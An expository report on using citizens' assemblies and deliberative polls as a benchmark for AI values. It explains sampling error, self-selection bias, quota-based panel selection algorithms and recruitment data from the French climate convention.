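# Sampling error, self-selection and dropout in mini-publics used as a standard for AI values

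## What a mini-public is and how its judgments become a standard for AI models

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, recruited at least partly by lottery, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgment. Governments have used mini-publics for advice on electoral reform, abortion law, nuclear power and climate policy. AI companies have recently helped to run some too, and researchers have begun to use the results as a standard for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers compare a model's answers, or its effect on users' opinions, with what the group concluded.

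A mini-public's judgments are only an estimate of the wider public's, because a few dozen or a few hundred people stand in for millions, most people who are invited decline, and some who accept leave before the end. Who ends up in the group can therefore produce either a gap or a close match between its judgments and a model's.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed the idea in 1970 under the name "minipopulus". *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) quotes his later, fuller sketch, in which perhaps a thousand citizens, drawn at random from the whole country, deliberate on one issue for about a year and then announce their choices. Choosing people for a public task by lottery has long been called sortition.

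The lottery usually has two steps. Organisers write to a random sample of the population, and the people who reply that they are willing to take part form the pool. The organisers then draw the panel, the people who will serve, from the pool. The process that follows has several names. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) lists "citizens' assemblies", "citizens' panels", "deliberative polls" and "sortitions". Two forms matter most for work on AI.

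The members of a citizens' assembly meet over several days or months. They first hear from experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue, and can usually ask for more information or other speakers. They then weigh the options in discussions led by trained facilitators, draft recommendations together and vote on them. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 100 members and considered five subjects, including abortion, on which the government then called a referendum. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Česnulaitytė found that six full-scale assemblies averaged 90 members and almost 19 days of meetings over 47 weeks. She classes shorter and smaller versions, which averaged 34 members and about four days, as citizens' juries or panels, but many organisers call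 those assemblies too.

In a deliberative poll, participants answer a questionnaire, receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with a moderator, question competing experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again. They don't make a joint decision at the end. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988, and more than 150 polls have been held so far, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* The polls in Česnulaitytė's data averaged 226 people and lasted less than two days. In one of the best known, the South Korean government brought together 471 citizens for three days in 2017 to consider whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They favoured finishing the reactors, and the government went ahead with construction.

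An assembly can produce a proposal that nobody had suggested at the start, but it writes the proposal in its own words, so a researcher has to adapt the wording to put the same question to a model. A poll produces figures on fixed questions that a researcher can give to a model word for word. This is probably why most comparisons with models so far use polls.

### How large they are

Most mini-publics are small. When Spada and Peixoto examined the OECD's database of cases in July 2024, the median number of participants was 40. Three quarters of the cases had fewer than 78, and only six had more than 800.

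Newer counts cover the number of cases, not their size. The OECD reported in 2025 that public authorities in 28 member countries had held 716 such processes between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants. The OECD's *Innovative public participation* gives 733 cases for the same years across 34 countries, including some non-members, and the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) reports more than 800 since 1971. All of these counts are probably too low, since Mehr Demokratie's *2025 review* (2026) lists over 400 cases in Germany alone, at every level of government and in many formats.

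Dividing 80,000 participants by 716 cases gives an average of about 112 people per case, but the median of 40 is a better guide to the size of a typical mini-public. A few very large events raise the average, and one case can include several separate panels. The 289 cases in the 2020 data, for example, had 763 panels.

The panels that researchers and companies have used for questions about AI are larger than that. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado took part in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, a poll on rules for algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, in a forum supported by Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and other companies. America in One Room,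 a 2019 deliberative poll that several AI studies have reused, had 526 participants. So a panel of 100 to 500 is large for this field. Even then, the total can overstate the sample behind a particular verdict, because a verdict for India or Colorado alone rests on only some of the participants.

### Why considered judgments appeal as a standard

Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a model towards the preferred kind. *Justice After Identity* (2026) objects that preferences are evidence about how a model should behave but cannot be the final standard, because some procedure still has to weigh them and settle conflicts between them. The paper draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that moral reasoning works by adjusting considered judgments, general principles and background theories until they fit together. A mini-public makes people test their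 first reactions against evidence and one another's views, though it does not carry out Rawls's method.

Advocates of deliberative polls have long criticized ordinary surveys on similar grounds. A single citizen has little reason to spend hours studying tax policy or reactor safety, so a survey often records an impression the person got from a headline. The OECD says mini-publics produce "public judgements rather than public opinion".

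*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which compares how chatbots shift users' views with how deliberative polls shifted participants' views, describes a further attraction for AI. People who disagree about immigration or taxes will never agree on which way a chatbot should push its users, but they may still agree that balanced information and talk with opponents are a fair way for anyone to change their mind. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts choose the briefing materials, that results go out of date, and that the method comes from Western liberal thought. They also advise against training models to match the polls.

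According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants in the forum on AI agents favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of agents for medical and financial tasks, but were open to them if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. An agent that moved a user's money without asking would violate a standard based on these views.

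### Four forms of verdict

A verdict is the panel's result on one question. It can be a majority, a percentage, an average or a change in the average. A model can match the panel on one of these but not another.

When the standard is a majority vote, the model only has to take the same side as the majority. This comparison is the easiest to explain but loses the most information, because votes of 51 and 95 percent count the same. Assemblies mostly decide by simple majority, though Spada and Peixoto cite several handbooks that recommend a threshold of around 80 percent. Under such a rule, a proposal can fail with 70 percent support, and it would be a mistake to mark a model down for favouring that proposal as if the panel had opposed it.

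A percentage is harder for a model to match. If 60 percent of a panel supports a measure, a model that always gives the same answer will show either 0 or 100 percent support. Researchers therefore have the model answer as many different people, each with an age, sex, education and other traits. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, created 640 such Korean personas and compared them with national surveys. On one question about how to raise the birth rate, all 640 personas took the same side, compared with 61 percent of the real respondents.

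Where the questionnaire uses a scale, say from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), the verdict is often an average, and a single number from the model is enough. But an average of 5 can mean that everyone is near the middle or that half the panel is at 0 and half at 10. *Justice After Identity* warns that one moderate answer can hide clusters of people with incompatible values.

The last form is the change in the average between the two questionnaires. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used it with America in One Room. On five questions about supporters of the opposing party, the human participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Wali and Tayyab then had models answer as those same participants, before and after reading briefing material. GPT-5.1 became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash became less hostile, but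 by 1.36 points, more than six times the human change. To match this kind of verdict, a model must shift in the same direction and by roughly the same amount as the panel, but it can start from a different position. A panel that goes from 3 to 4 and a model that goes from 8 to 9 show the same change but hold opposite views. Hewitt and colleagues also used changes in the average, but the opinions that had to move were those of the chatbot's users.

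### What the public thinks now, and what it would think

Anyone scoring a model against a panel must first say what the panel stands for. It could be what the public thinks now, or what the public would think if everyone had gone through the same learning and discussion. The two can put support for a policy on opposite sides of 50 percent. In a British deliberative poll of January 2010, 60 percent of participants wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union before the discussions, and 45 percent wanted one afterwards. Support for lowering the voting age to 16 rose from 40 to 51 percent. A model whose answers favored the referendum would have matched the majority view before the discussions but not after.

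Spada and Peixoto distinguish between input and output representativeness. Input representativeness is how closely the panel's opinions before the discussion match those of the population. Output representativeness is how closely the panel's final decision matches what the population would decide after a similar process. An ordinary survey can check input representativeness, but output representativeness can't be checked directly because no country has ever put its whole population through a deliberative poll.

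The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which promotes the method, holds that participants' changes in opinion represent the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged. The stated aim of its *America in One Room* is to find out what Americans "would really think". The political theorist Cristina Lafont objects that participants who have changed their minds no longer represent the preferences of everyone else. Fishkin and others reply that a mini-public was never meant to copy raw preferences. Lafont is right that the participants no longer represent present opinion, and Fishkin and others are right that this was not the aim, but their reply does not show that a different panel would have reached the same conclusions. Participants influence one another, so their final answers, unlike survey answers, are no longer independent, and a single panel shows only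 one way the discussion could have gone.

Jang and colleagues tested models against both targets. They built simulated citizens from the records of 498 real respondents in the Korean reactor poll and compared them with the panel at several stages. The simulated citizens did not match the panel's opinions at the start or the way those opinions later changed. Researchers with only the final percentages could not have told these two failures apart.

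### Random error and bias

Suppose 60 percent of a country supports a policy, and organisers draw 40 people purely at random, all of whom turn up. The panel will rarely contain exactly 24 supporters, because chance determines who is drawn. This is called random error. Spada and Peixoto calculate that 95 percent of such panels would show support between 45 and 75 percent, so an unlucky draw can turn a clear majority into a minority before deliberation begins.

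The standard error is the usual measure of sampling error. It is roughly how far a random panel's result typically lies from the true value, a little under 8 percentage points in this example. A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range around the panel's result. Over repeated random samples, ranges computed this way contain the true value a stated share of the time, most often 95 percent. Larger panels have smaller standard errors and narrower intervals. With about 370 people instead of 40, the margin on either side shrinks from 15 points to 5.

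Now suppose that supporters of the policy are keener to take part, so that they make up 70 percent of the people willing to serve but only 60 percent of the country. In most random panels of 40 from this pool, support would fall between 56 and 84 percent. In most panels of 1,000, it would fall between 67 and 73 percent, a range that excludes the true figure of 60. The ten-point gap is bias, an error that pushes every panel in the same direction, and making the panel larger does not reduce it. Panels of 40 have the same bias, and their range includes 60 only because it is wider.

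In the median case that Spada and Peixoto found, only about 4 percent of invited people enter the pool, so a gap of this kind could be large. A published interval normally doesn't account for it. For the drop of 0.21 points in hostility, Wali and Tayyab give a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.33, which excludes zero, so luck in the draw is unlikely to explain the whole drop. But we can't tell from the interval whether hostility was easier to reduce in people who agreed to spend a weekend talking politics with strangers than in those who stayed at home.

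Discussion can also make the effects of bias worse. Spada and Peixoto imagine a panel choosing between options A and B, with one part of the population missing. The missing people would have made arguments that persuaded the whole panel to choose B. Without them, the panel votes overwhelmingly for A, and the size of the majority makes the result look reliable.

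## Drawing the panel by lottery and quotas

Volunteers differ from the rest of the public, and organisers try to correct for this when they draw the panel. They can only correct for traits they have recorded, such as sex and education. The correction also makes some volunteers far more likely to be selected than others, so the usual formulas for sampling error do not apply directly.

### The two-stage draw

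Quotas take effect at the second step, when the organisers draw the panel from the pool. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) explain in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that the organisers fix the quotas, the panel size and the number of invitations before sending any letters. Once the pool is complete, an algorithm runs a lottery that can only produce panels that meet the quotas.

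Invitation methods vary by country. German municipalities keep their own population registers, so the organisers of a national assembly must choose cities and decide how many letters to send to each. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) presents two algorithms for this and tests them on data from the German assembly on nutrition. French organisers have dialled random telephone numbers instead.

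A quota sets the minimum and maximum number of panel members from a group. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women. Organisers usually set quotas on gender, age, education and other traits relevant to the topic, roughly in line with each group's share of the population. They have to choose these traits before the selection algorithm can run, as *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) points out, and no algorithm can balance a trait that nobody asked about. If a panel on AI has no quota for how often people use chatbots, it may meet every quota and still consist mostly of heavy users.

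### A panel of 100 with two quotas

Suppose half of a country's adults are women and 35 percent of adults have a degree. A thousand people volunteer for a panel of 100: 400 women with degrees, 300 men with degrees, 50 women without and 250 men without. A plain lottery would give each of them a 10 percent chance, and the average panel would have 70 graduates, twice as many as it should. The organisers therefore require exactly 50 women and exactly 35 graduates. (Real quotas usually allow a little leeway, but exact numbers keep the arithmetic simple.)

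With these quotas, the volunteers cannot all have an equal chance of selection. The 700 graduates compete for 35 seats, so their average chance is 5 percent, while the 300 other volunteers compete for 65 seats, so theirs is about 22 percent. No selection algorithm can remove this gap, because it follows from the pool and the quotas alone.

The quotas fix the number of women and the number of graduates, but the number of women with degrees can be anything from 0 to 35. A panel with 20 of them must also have 15 men with degrees, 30 women without and 35 men without. A panel with 35 of them has no men with degrees, but it also meets both quotas. The selection algorithm determines how often each kind of panel is drawn.

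### What the selection algorithms optimise

Older algorithms fill the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seem unlikely to cause a quota violation later. They usually find a panel that meets the quotas, but they do not control anyone's chance of being on it. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, tested one of them, LEGACY, on the pools of ten real assemblies. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4 percent, but at least one volunteer's chance under LEGACY was 0.03 percent or less. The volunteers with the lowest chances tended to combine several traits that were too common in the pool.

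The same paper introduced LEXIMIN, which makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. It builds a list of panels that meet the quotas, adding panels until no further one would improve the result, and assigns a probability to each. It then draws one panel from the list. In the pool of 1,727, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6 percent. Across the ten pools, the lowest chance was between 26 and 65 percent of the average chance. In the example above, LEXIMIN gives every graduate a 5 percent chance, the best possible minimum when 700 people share 35 seats, but women without degrees have a 60 percent chance.

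Volunteers report their own traits, so a difference that large rewards lying. A woman who hides her degree would raise her chance of selection from 5 to about 59 percent. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that in some pools a volunteer can guarantee selection this way. Organisers told them that people who misreport usually act alone and claim to belong to groups that are scarce in the pool, especially where the claim is hard to check. The panel then meets its quota on paper but has fewer members of the scarce group than recorded.

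Minimax does the reverse of LEXIMIN and makes the highest chance as low as possible. It is much harder to manipulate, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. In the example, it always picks the panel without any male graduates. Baharav and Flanigan therefore proposed Goldilocks, which minimises the sum of two ratios:

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

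The first ratio is large when a volunteer has a very high chance of selection, and the second is large when a volunteer has a very low chance. On seven of nine real pools, Goldilocks came within 10 percent of both the best possible highest chance and the best possible lowest chance. This result is slightly less impressive because in four of the nine pools the quotas forced at least one volunteer onto every panel, so all the algorithms had the same highest chance. In the most difficult pool, Goldilocks' highest chance was 1.38 times the best possible, compared with 3.5 times for LEXIMIN.

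The MAXENTROPY algorithm in *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely, rather than aiming to equalise volunteers' chances. This is equivalent to drawing 100 volunteers at random and redrawing until the panel meets the quotas. Repeated redrawing would take far too long, so the algorithm counts the acceptable panels and uses the counts to sample from them. It drew a panel in 78 of 86 real cases. However, some volunteers have a low chance of selection. In the 47 cases that all the algorithms could handle, the lowest chance averaged 3.4 percent, compared with 8.0 for LEXIMIN, 7.7 for Goldilocks and 2.1 for LEGACY.

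In the example, the chances of selection, in percent, are as follows:

| Algorithm | Women with degrees (400) | Men with degrees (300) | Women without (50) | Men without (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 5.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 | 14.0 |
| Minimax | 8.8 | 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Goldilocks | 5.7 | 4.1 | 54.5 | 15.1 |
| MAXENTROPY | 7.2 | 2.1 | 42.7 | 17.5 |

These differences can affect the verdict. Suppose a policy has 60 percent support in three of the groups and 20 percent among men with degrees, and that volunteers hold the same views as the rest of their group. With the same pool and quotas, average support on the panel would be 54 percent under LEXIMIN, 55 under Goldilocks, 57 under MAXENTROPY and 60 under Minimax. If men with degrees make up 17 percent of the population, support in the population would be 53 percent.

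LEXIMIN comes closest here, but its list contains only a small fraction of the acceptable panels, as does Goldilocks's, a weakness the table does not show. De Azevedo and Gölz left one trait at a time, such as age, out of the quotas and checked how often each algorithm's panels met the missing quota by chance. In many cases, no panel on LEXIMIN's list did, so the group covered by that quota could never have had its proper share of seats. MAXENTROPY did better than LEXIMIN. This matters for any study of values, because the opinion researchers want to measure is itself a trait without a quota. A variant, FAIRMAXENTROPY, aims to give people the same chances of selection as LEXIMIN but spreads those chances over far more panels. It also did better than LEXIMIN on this test, but it is slow and could handle only 48 of the 86 cases.

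### How much stratifying reduces sampling error

When there is only one trait and the quotas are exact, MAXENTROPY is identical to stratified sampling, which draws a set number of people at random from each group. Statisticians have a simple formula for this case. Let Wₕ be group h's share of the population, pₕ the support for a policy in that group, p the support overall and n the sample size. If each group has its proportional share of the sample, the variance of the estimated support (the square of its standard error) is

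[p(1 − p) − Σ Wₕ(pₕ − p)²] ÷ n

Without the sum, this formula gives the variance of a simple random sample. The sum measures how far the groups' levels of support lie from the overall level. If all groups have the same level of support, the sum is zero and stratifying does not reduce the variance.

If two equal groups support a policy at 55 and 45 percent, overall support is 50 percent and p(1 − p) is 0.25. Each group is 0.05 from the overall figure, so the variance between groups is 0.05², or 0.0025, and quotas that match the groups' population shares reduce the sampling variance by 1 percent. For a sample of 100, the 95 percent margin of error shrinks from 9.80 to 9.75 points. If support were 80 and 20 percent, the variance would fall by 36 percent and the margin to 7.8 points, the same as for a simple random sample of 156. But men and women, or young and old, rarely differ by 60 points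 on a policy.

Stratifying can even slightly increase the variance. *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008) shows that this can happen when nobody can be drawn twice, as on any real panel. If a population of N people is divided into m groups of equal size with the same level of support, the variance rises by a factor of (N − 1)/(N − m). In a country of millions, the increase is too small to notice.

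The formula applies to groups that do not overlap, but most mini-publics have overlapping quotas. For example, a woman with a degree counts towards the quotas for both women and graduates. Spada and Peixoto report that recruitment firms often recommend two or three "hard" targets, for which they fill each combination of traits separately, and several "soft" ones, for which they only balance the totals. A panel of 50 could have hard targets for five age groups, five levels of education and two sexes, with one seat for each combination. Spada and Peixoto argue that soft targets may bias the estimate and do not clearly make the panel more representative.

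Separate quotas reduce the error about as much as crossed ones when the effects of the traits add up. Suppose a degree raises support by 20 points among both men and women, and women are 10 points more supportive than men, with or without a degree. Every panel with 50 women and 35 graduates then has the same expected support, however many of the women are graduates. Separate quotas fail when opinion depends on the combination of traits, as with the male graduates who opposed the policy in the earlier example.

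### Whether every crossed group needs a seat

The number of combinations grows quickly as traits are added. Spada and Peixoto take age, income, education and location, each divided into five equal groups, and add gender with two. This makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel would need at least 1,250 people even if only one person represented each combination. If one of the first four traits instead has a minority of one in ten, the minimum rises to 2,500.

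Organisers can set joint quotas for some traits and separate quotas for the rest. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) gives the example of joint quotas for gender and race with a separate quota for income. But with a panel of 40 or 100, organisers have to leave most combinations of traits to chance.

Kyle Redman, who designs and runs mini-publics, replied to the argument in *How representative is it really?*, a published exchange with Spada and Peixoto. He holds that a probability sample can reflect the wider population without covering every combination, which is why the sample size a survey needs hardly changes once the population exceeds about 20,000. He considers covering every combination a different, political aim, and an impractical one. Spada and Peixoto answered that stratification has statistical benefits only if the groups do not overlap, and that no form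 of stratification can justify a panel of 70 or fewer.

Redman is right about random samples. A survey of 1,000 people must leave at least 250 of the 1,250 combinations empty, and it still estimates national support to within about 3 points. But his point depends on the sample being random, and a mini-public draws its members from the few percent of people who accepted the invitation. If young women without degrees rarely volunteer, and those who do are unusual, the separate quotas for women, young people and people without degrees will not reveal it. An empty combination also does more harm in a mini-public than in a survey, because nobody is there to make that group's arguments to the others. Redman ended the exchange by calling the processes "broadly representative – just not statistically representative".

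### What an evaluator should ask for

Anyone who wants to compare a model with a panel should ask the organisers for the quotas, the make-up of the pool, the selection algorithm and each member's chance of selection. The make-up should include combinations of traits, because totals for each trait would not show that only 50 of the 1,000 volunteers in the example were women without degrees. It also helps to know which members joined as alternates, since *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that members often drop out around the first day.

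Organisers can easily supply each volunteer's chance of selection because LEXIMIN computes it exactly, and some have made these chances public. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped turn LEXIMIN's output into a list of 1,000 numbered panels, and lottery machines drew the three digits of the winning number at a live event. Every volunteer could see how many panels they were on, and someone on 50 of them had a 5 percent chance of selection.

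*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) explains that survey statisticians can work with unequal chances of selection as long as they know the chances and can use them as weights. They usually divide each person's answer by that person's chance of selection, so that people who were unlikely to be chosen count for more. In a mini-public, however, these chances describe only the step from the pool to the panel, so the weights would recreate the pool rather than represent the public. In the example, they would turn a panel with 35 percent graduates back into one with 70 percent. Estimating the public's views also requires each person's chance of accepting the invitation, which researchers have to infer from other data.

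Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied this kind of lottery to AI training. From PRISM, a dataset in which people from several countries rated chatbots' answers, they used LEXIMIN to draw a panel of 145 raters, the largest that could meet their quotas. The panel matched US adults on seven traits, each within 10 percent of its target share. They trained one version of a model on the panel's ratings alone and another on everyone's ratings, weighting each rater by the chance of selection, rather than its inverse, to reproduce the average panel instead of the pool. The panel never met for discussion, so it was not a mini-public in the full sense. Its makeup also depended heavily on the choice of traits. Country was not one of the seven, so the panel that matched US adults included people from other countries.

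Even with all this information, a quota-bound draw has no simple standard error. The textbook formula, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, applies when people are drawn independently and with equal chances. Under LEXIMIN, the chances in the example range from 5 to 60 percent, and one person's selection affects another's, because each graduate who gets a seat leaves one fewer for the other graduates. A correct formula needs the chance that each pair of volunteers serves together. De Azevedo and Gölz warn that when the algorithm works from a short list of panels, the selections of some volunteers can be extremely correlated. Some pairs may never serve together, in which case a single panel can't provide an unbiased estimate of the variance.

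An evaluator who has the pool's data can estimate part of the sampling error by simulation. For example, if the sign-up form asked all the volunteers whether they trust AI companies, the evaluator can rerun the lottery thousands of times, or go through a published list of 1,000 panels, and see how much the share of trusting members varies between panels. This measures the chance variation from the final lottery for any question that the whole pool answered. It does not measure the chance variation from the invitations, or the difference between the people who accepted and the far larger number who did not.

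## Measuring who accepts the invitation

Most people invited to a mini-public never join the pool of volunteers, and organisers usually know little about them beyond an address or a telephone number. The resulting bias in the verdict depends on how many people stay away and how much their opinions differ from the volunteers'. Organisers can easily count the people who stay away but rarely learn their opinions.

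### Acceptance rates

The acceptance rate is the share of invited people who agree to enter the pool. Spada and Peixoto found a median of 4 percent across the 343 cases in the OECD's database with a usable figure. Nine in ten cases were below 11 percent, and only four of the 343 were above 40 percent. These numbers are rough because about half the cases in the database have no acceptance rate, and Spada and Peixoto had to discard 26 cases with a rate of zero and one with a rate of 367 percent.

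Organisers also count different things as acceptance. For the UK's Citizens' Assembly on Brexit in 2017, recruiters contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool. The acceptance rate is therefore 55 or 23 percent, depending on which group is counted. The lower figure is the right one for judging self-selection, because the panel could only come from those 1,155 people.

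Shorter events tend to attract more of the people invited. *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) gives acceptance rates ranging from 1 percent for events by the American organisation AmericaSpeaks to 20 percent for deliberative polls, with Ontario at 5.7 percent and British Columbia at 7.4 percent. Most comparisons with AI models use deliberative polls, so their acceptance rates are probably above the median, though even at 20 percent, four out of five people invited do not take part.

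### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

President Emmanuel Macron announced the convention in April 2019 in response to the Yellow Vest protests. Its members were to propose ways of cutting French greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level. It is one of the few mini-publics with figures for every stage of recruitment, thanks to Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021), in *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?*

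The polling company Harris Interactive generated 300,000 telephone numbers at random, 85 percent of them mobile. From 26 August to 23 September 2019, its staff made calls between six and nine in the evening and sent more than 40,000 text messages.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone numbers generated | 300,000 | |
| Existing numbers contacted | 96,500 | 32% |
| People who picked up or replied to a text | 11,400 | 12% |
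| People interested in taking part | 4,100 | 36% |
| People selected | 191 | 5% |
| Still available before the first session | 175 | 92% |
| Summoned | 165 | 94% |
| Present at the first session | 159 | 96% |

Of the 11,400 people who engaged with the recruiters, 6,600 declined and 700 were ineligible because they were under 16 or lived abroad. By far the largest loss came earlier, when about 85,100 of the contacted numbers, or 88 percent, led to no conversation or reply. Many of these people probably never learned what the call was about and so never decided whether to accept the invitation.

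The acceptance rate is 4.2 percent of the phone numbers contacted, close to the OECD median. The same acceptances amount to 36 percent of the people who engaged, or 1.4 percent of the phone numbers generated.

The day after the calls ended, CESE (2019), the national advisory council that hosted the convention, published a different figure, announcing that recruiters had contacted more than 255,000 people. This was probably a count of telephone numbers. In July, CESE's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2019) had set out a plan to call about 300,000 people, 85 percent of them on mobile phones, and 85 percent of 300,000 is exactly 255,000. CESE also wrote of drawing more than 250,000 telephone numbers, while an English-language booklet from the Citizens' Convention on Climate gives the number drawn as more than 300,000. Fabre and colleagues' 96,500 is the better denominator because it excludes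 numbers that did not exist.

The 191 people selected were 150 full members and 41 substitutes. After 16 withdrew at the last minute, the organisers summoned 150 members and 15 substitutes, and the substitutes who came became full members. Seven people had not come through the telephone lottery. Five represented the overseas territories but were studying in mainland France, and the other two were living in deep poverty and had been recruited by a charity.

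The organisers later recruited 14 more people, eight in October and six in January, to refill the reserve. By the seventh session, the convention had 160 members with much the same mix of ages, regions and education as at the start. Replacements like these can keep a panel close to its quotas, but they do not reduce self-selection, because the new members are volunteers too.

### How the members differed from the French public

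Harris Interactive did not exactly meet its quotas for sex, age, occupation, education, region and type of settlement. People without the baccalauréat, the exam at the end of secondary school, made up 41 percent of the members at the first session and 50 percent of the population. The Paris region had 25 percent of the members and 18 percent of the population. Managers and professionals were also overrepresented, making up 14 percent of the members and 9 percent of the population.

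To compare opinions, Fabre and colleagues put the same questions to the members and to two samples of about 1,000 people each, and also used existing national surveys. Members were slightly more likely than the public to think human activity causes climate change, and more likely to want France to act ahead of other countries. They ranked possible climate measures in a similar order to the public but rated them more favourably. Members and the public gave similar answers on how severe climate change will be and whether people must change their way of life.

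Members also differed from the public on matters unrelated to climate. They were slightly less in favour of taking from the rich to give to the poor, and they valued obedience in children less. They were also more trusting. About 87 percent believed that randomly chosen citizens can deliberate productively on complex issues, compared with about 30 percent of the public. However, members answered these questions after the convention had begun, so a good experience on the first day may explain part of the gap.

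The members' reasons for coming also point to self-selection. Apouey, Fourniau and Tournus (2022) report in *Des citoyennes délibératives et des citoyens délibératifs* that 41 percent named speeding up the ecological transition as one of their two main motives. People who think climate policy already goes too far would not have had that reason to give up their weekends.

Fabre and colleagues conclude that the convention was broadly representative, partly because they found that most of the public supported all but one of the proposals in the survey. This is a weak test, because two groups can both have a majority in favour and still be 20 points apart. Their surveys also ran in April to May and October to November 2020, at least six months after the members' first questionnaire, and they had no information on how the members voted in elections.

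The one exception was a proposal to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour. It won 59.7 percent of the votes in the convention but did not have majority support in the surveys. A model that opposed the lower limit would have agreed with the public and disagreed with the convention. The discussions may have caused this difference, but some of it may have existed before they began. Among 28 members who answered questionnaires at both the first and fourth sessions, 52 percent favoured the lower limit at the first session.

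France's next national convention, on end-of-life care, was less representative of the population. Apouey, Pénigaud and Santoro report in *Citizens' Convention on End-of-Life (France, 2022–2023). Volumes 1 and 2* that its members matched the public on sex, age and region, but that people with higher education and better jobs were overrepresented. The Lisbon Citizens' Assembly did not stratify its selection. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that its members, much like elected politicians, had more formal education and more often held white-collar jobs than the city's population.

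### Why people stay away

Jacquet interviewed people who had refused to take part in a mini-public and found six kinds of reason, which Spada and Peixoto summarise. Some people were absorbed in their private lives, could not make the dates, or disliked public meetings. Others did not feel competent to discuss politics, felt alienated from it, or doubted that the event would change anything.

Not all of these reasons distort a verdict. When a nurse misses a panel on AI because she works that weekend, her absence distorts the verdict only if people who work such shifts hold different views on AI. Political alienation is more worrying, because people who distrust governments and large companies may well refuse an invitation from either, and they probably also have distinctive views on who should control AI.

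A survey in the Swiss canton of Glarus points to similar reasons. In autumn 2020, 2,710 citizens of three communities answered questions about their local assemblies, which are open to all voters and usually attract 4 to 5 percent of them. People attended more often if they were interested in local politics and confident that they understood it, and less often if they felt uneasy about speaking in public or about conflict at meetings. Higher education made no clear difference once the analysis included these and similar traits. If lottery-based panels work the same way, an education quota will bring in more people without degrees, but mostly the politically confident ones. The evidence is indirect because nobody is drawn by lot for these assemblies. Also, 70 percent of the people who received the questionnaire did not return it.

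In *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues tested whether the wording of an invitation affects who accepts it. In August 2023, Austria's statistics office invited 14,999 randomly selected people to one of nine one-day assemblies on the lessons of the Covid-19 pandemic. Each person received one of three letters, chosen at random. The standard "Ideas" letter asked for ideas and solutions. The "Experience" letter asked about people's experiences and problems. The "Voice" letter stressed that views differ and that people who are seldom heard should have a say.

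The Voice letter produced about 17 percent more acceptances than the standard letter, and the Experience letter made almost no difference. An increase of 17 percent would raise a 4 percent acceptance rate to only 4.7 percent. The 17 percent estimate is also imprecise, since it is only about twice its standard error.

Bechtold and colleagues report that the Voice letter worked mainly on people who had finished high school, and may even have put off those who had not. This result is doubtful because the model behind it lists no separate term for education, although graduates had more than twice non-graduates' odds of accepting, whichever letter they received. Without that term, the model compares graduates who received the Voice letter with everyone who received the standard letter, which mixes the letter's effect with that of education. Even if the letter had worked equally well on both groups,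 such a model would have given coefficients of roughly 0.8 for graduates and −0.1 for the rest, close to the reported 0.85 and −0.13.

The experiment also measured locus of control, a trait that organisers never have in their records. It is the extent to which people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean a stronger sense of control, 316 assembly participants averaged 3.95. The 2,603 people in a general survey averaged 3.50, almost two thirds of a standard deviation lower. Age may explain some of the gap, because the survey was meant for people under 60 and the assemblies included older members, who tended to score higher.

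Participants who received the Voice letter scored 0.13 to 0.18 points lower than those who received the standard letter, which closed roughly a quarter to a third of the gap. The remaining gap could matter for a panel on AI, because people who feel in charge of their lives may have different views on how much an AI agent should decide for its user.

### How large the error is

If a is the share of invited people who accept, A is the average opinion of the accepters and R is the average opinion of everyone else, the average in the population is

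aA + (1 − a)R

A panel drawn at random from the accepters has an expected average of A. Subtracting the population average from A gives the bias:

bias = (1 − a) × (A − R)

The bias is the share of people who refuse multiplied by the gap between accepters and refusers, where refusers include people who never noticed the invitation.

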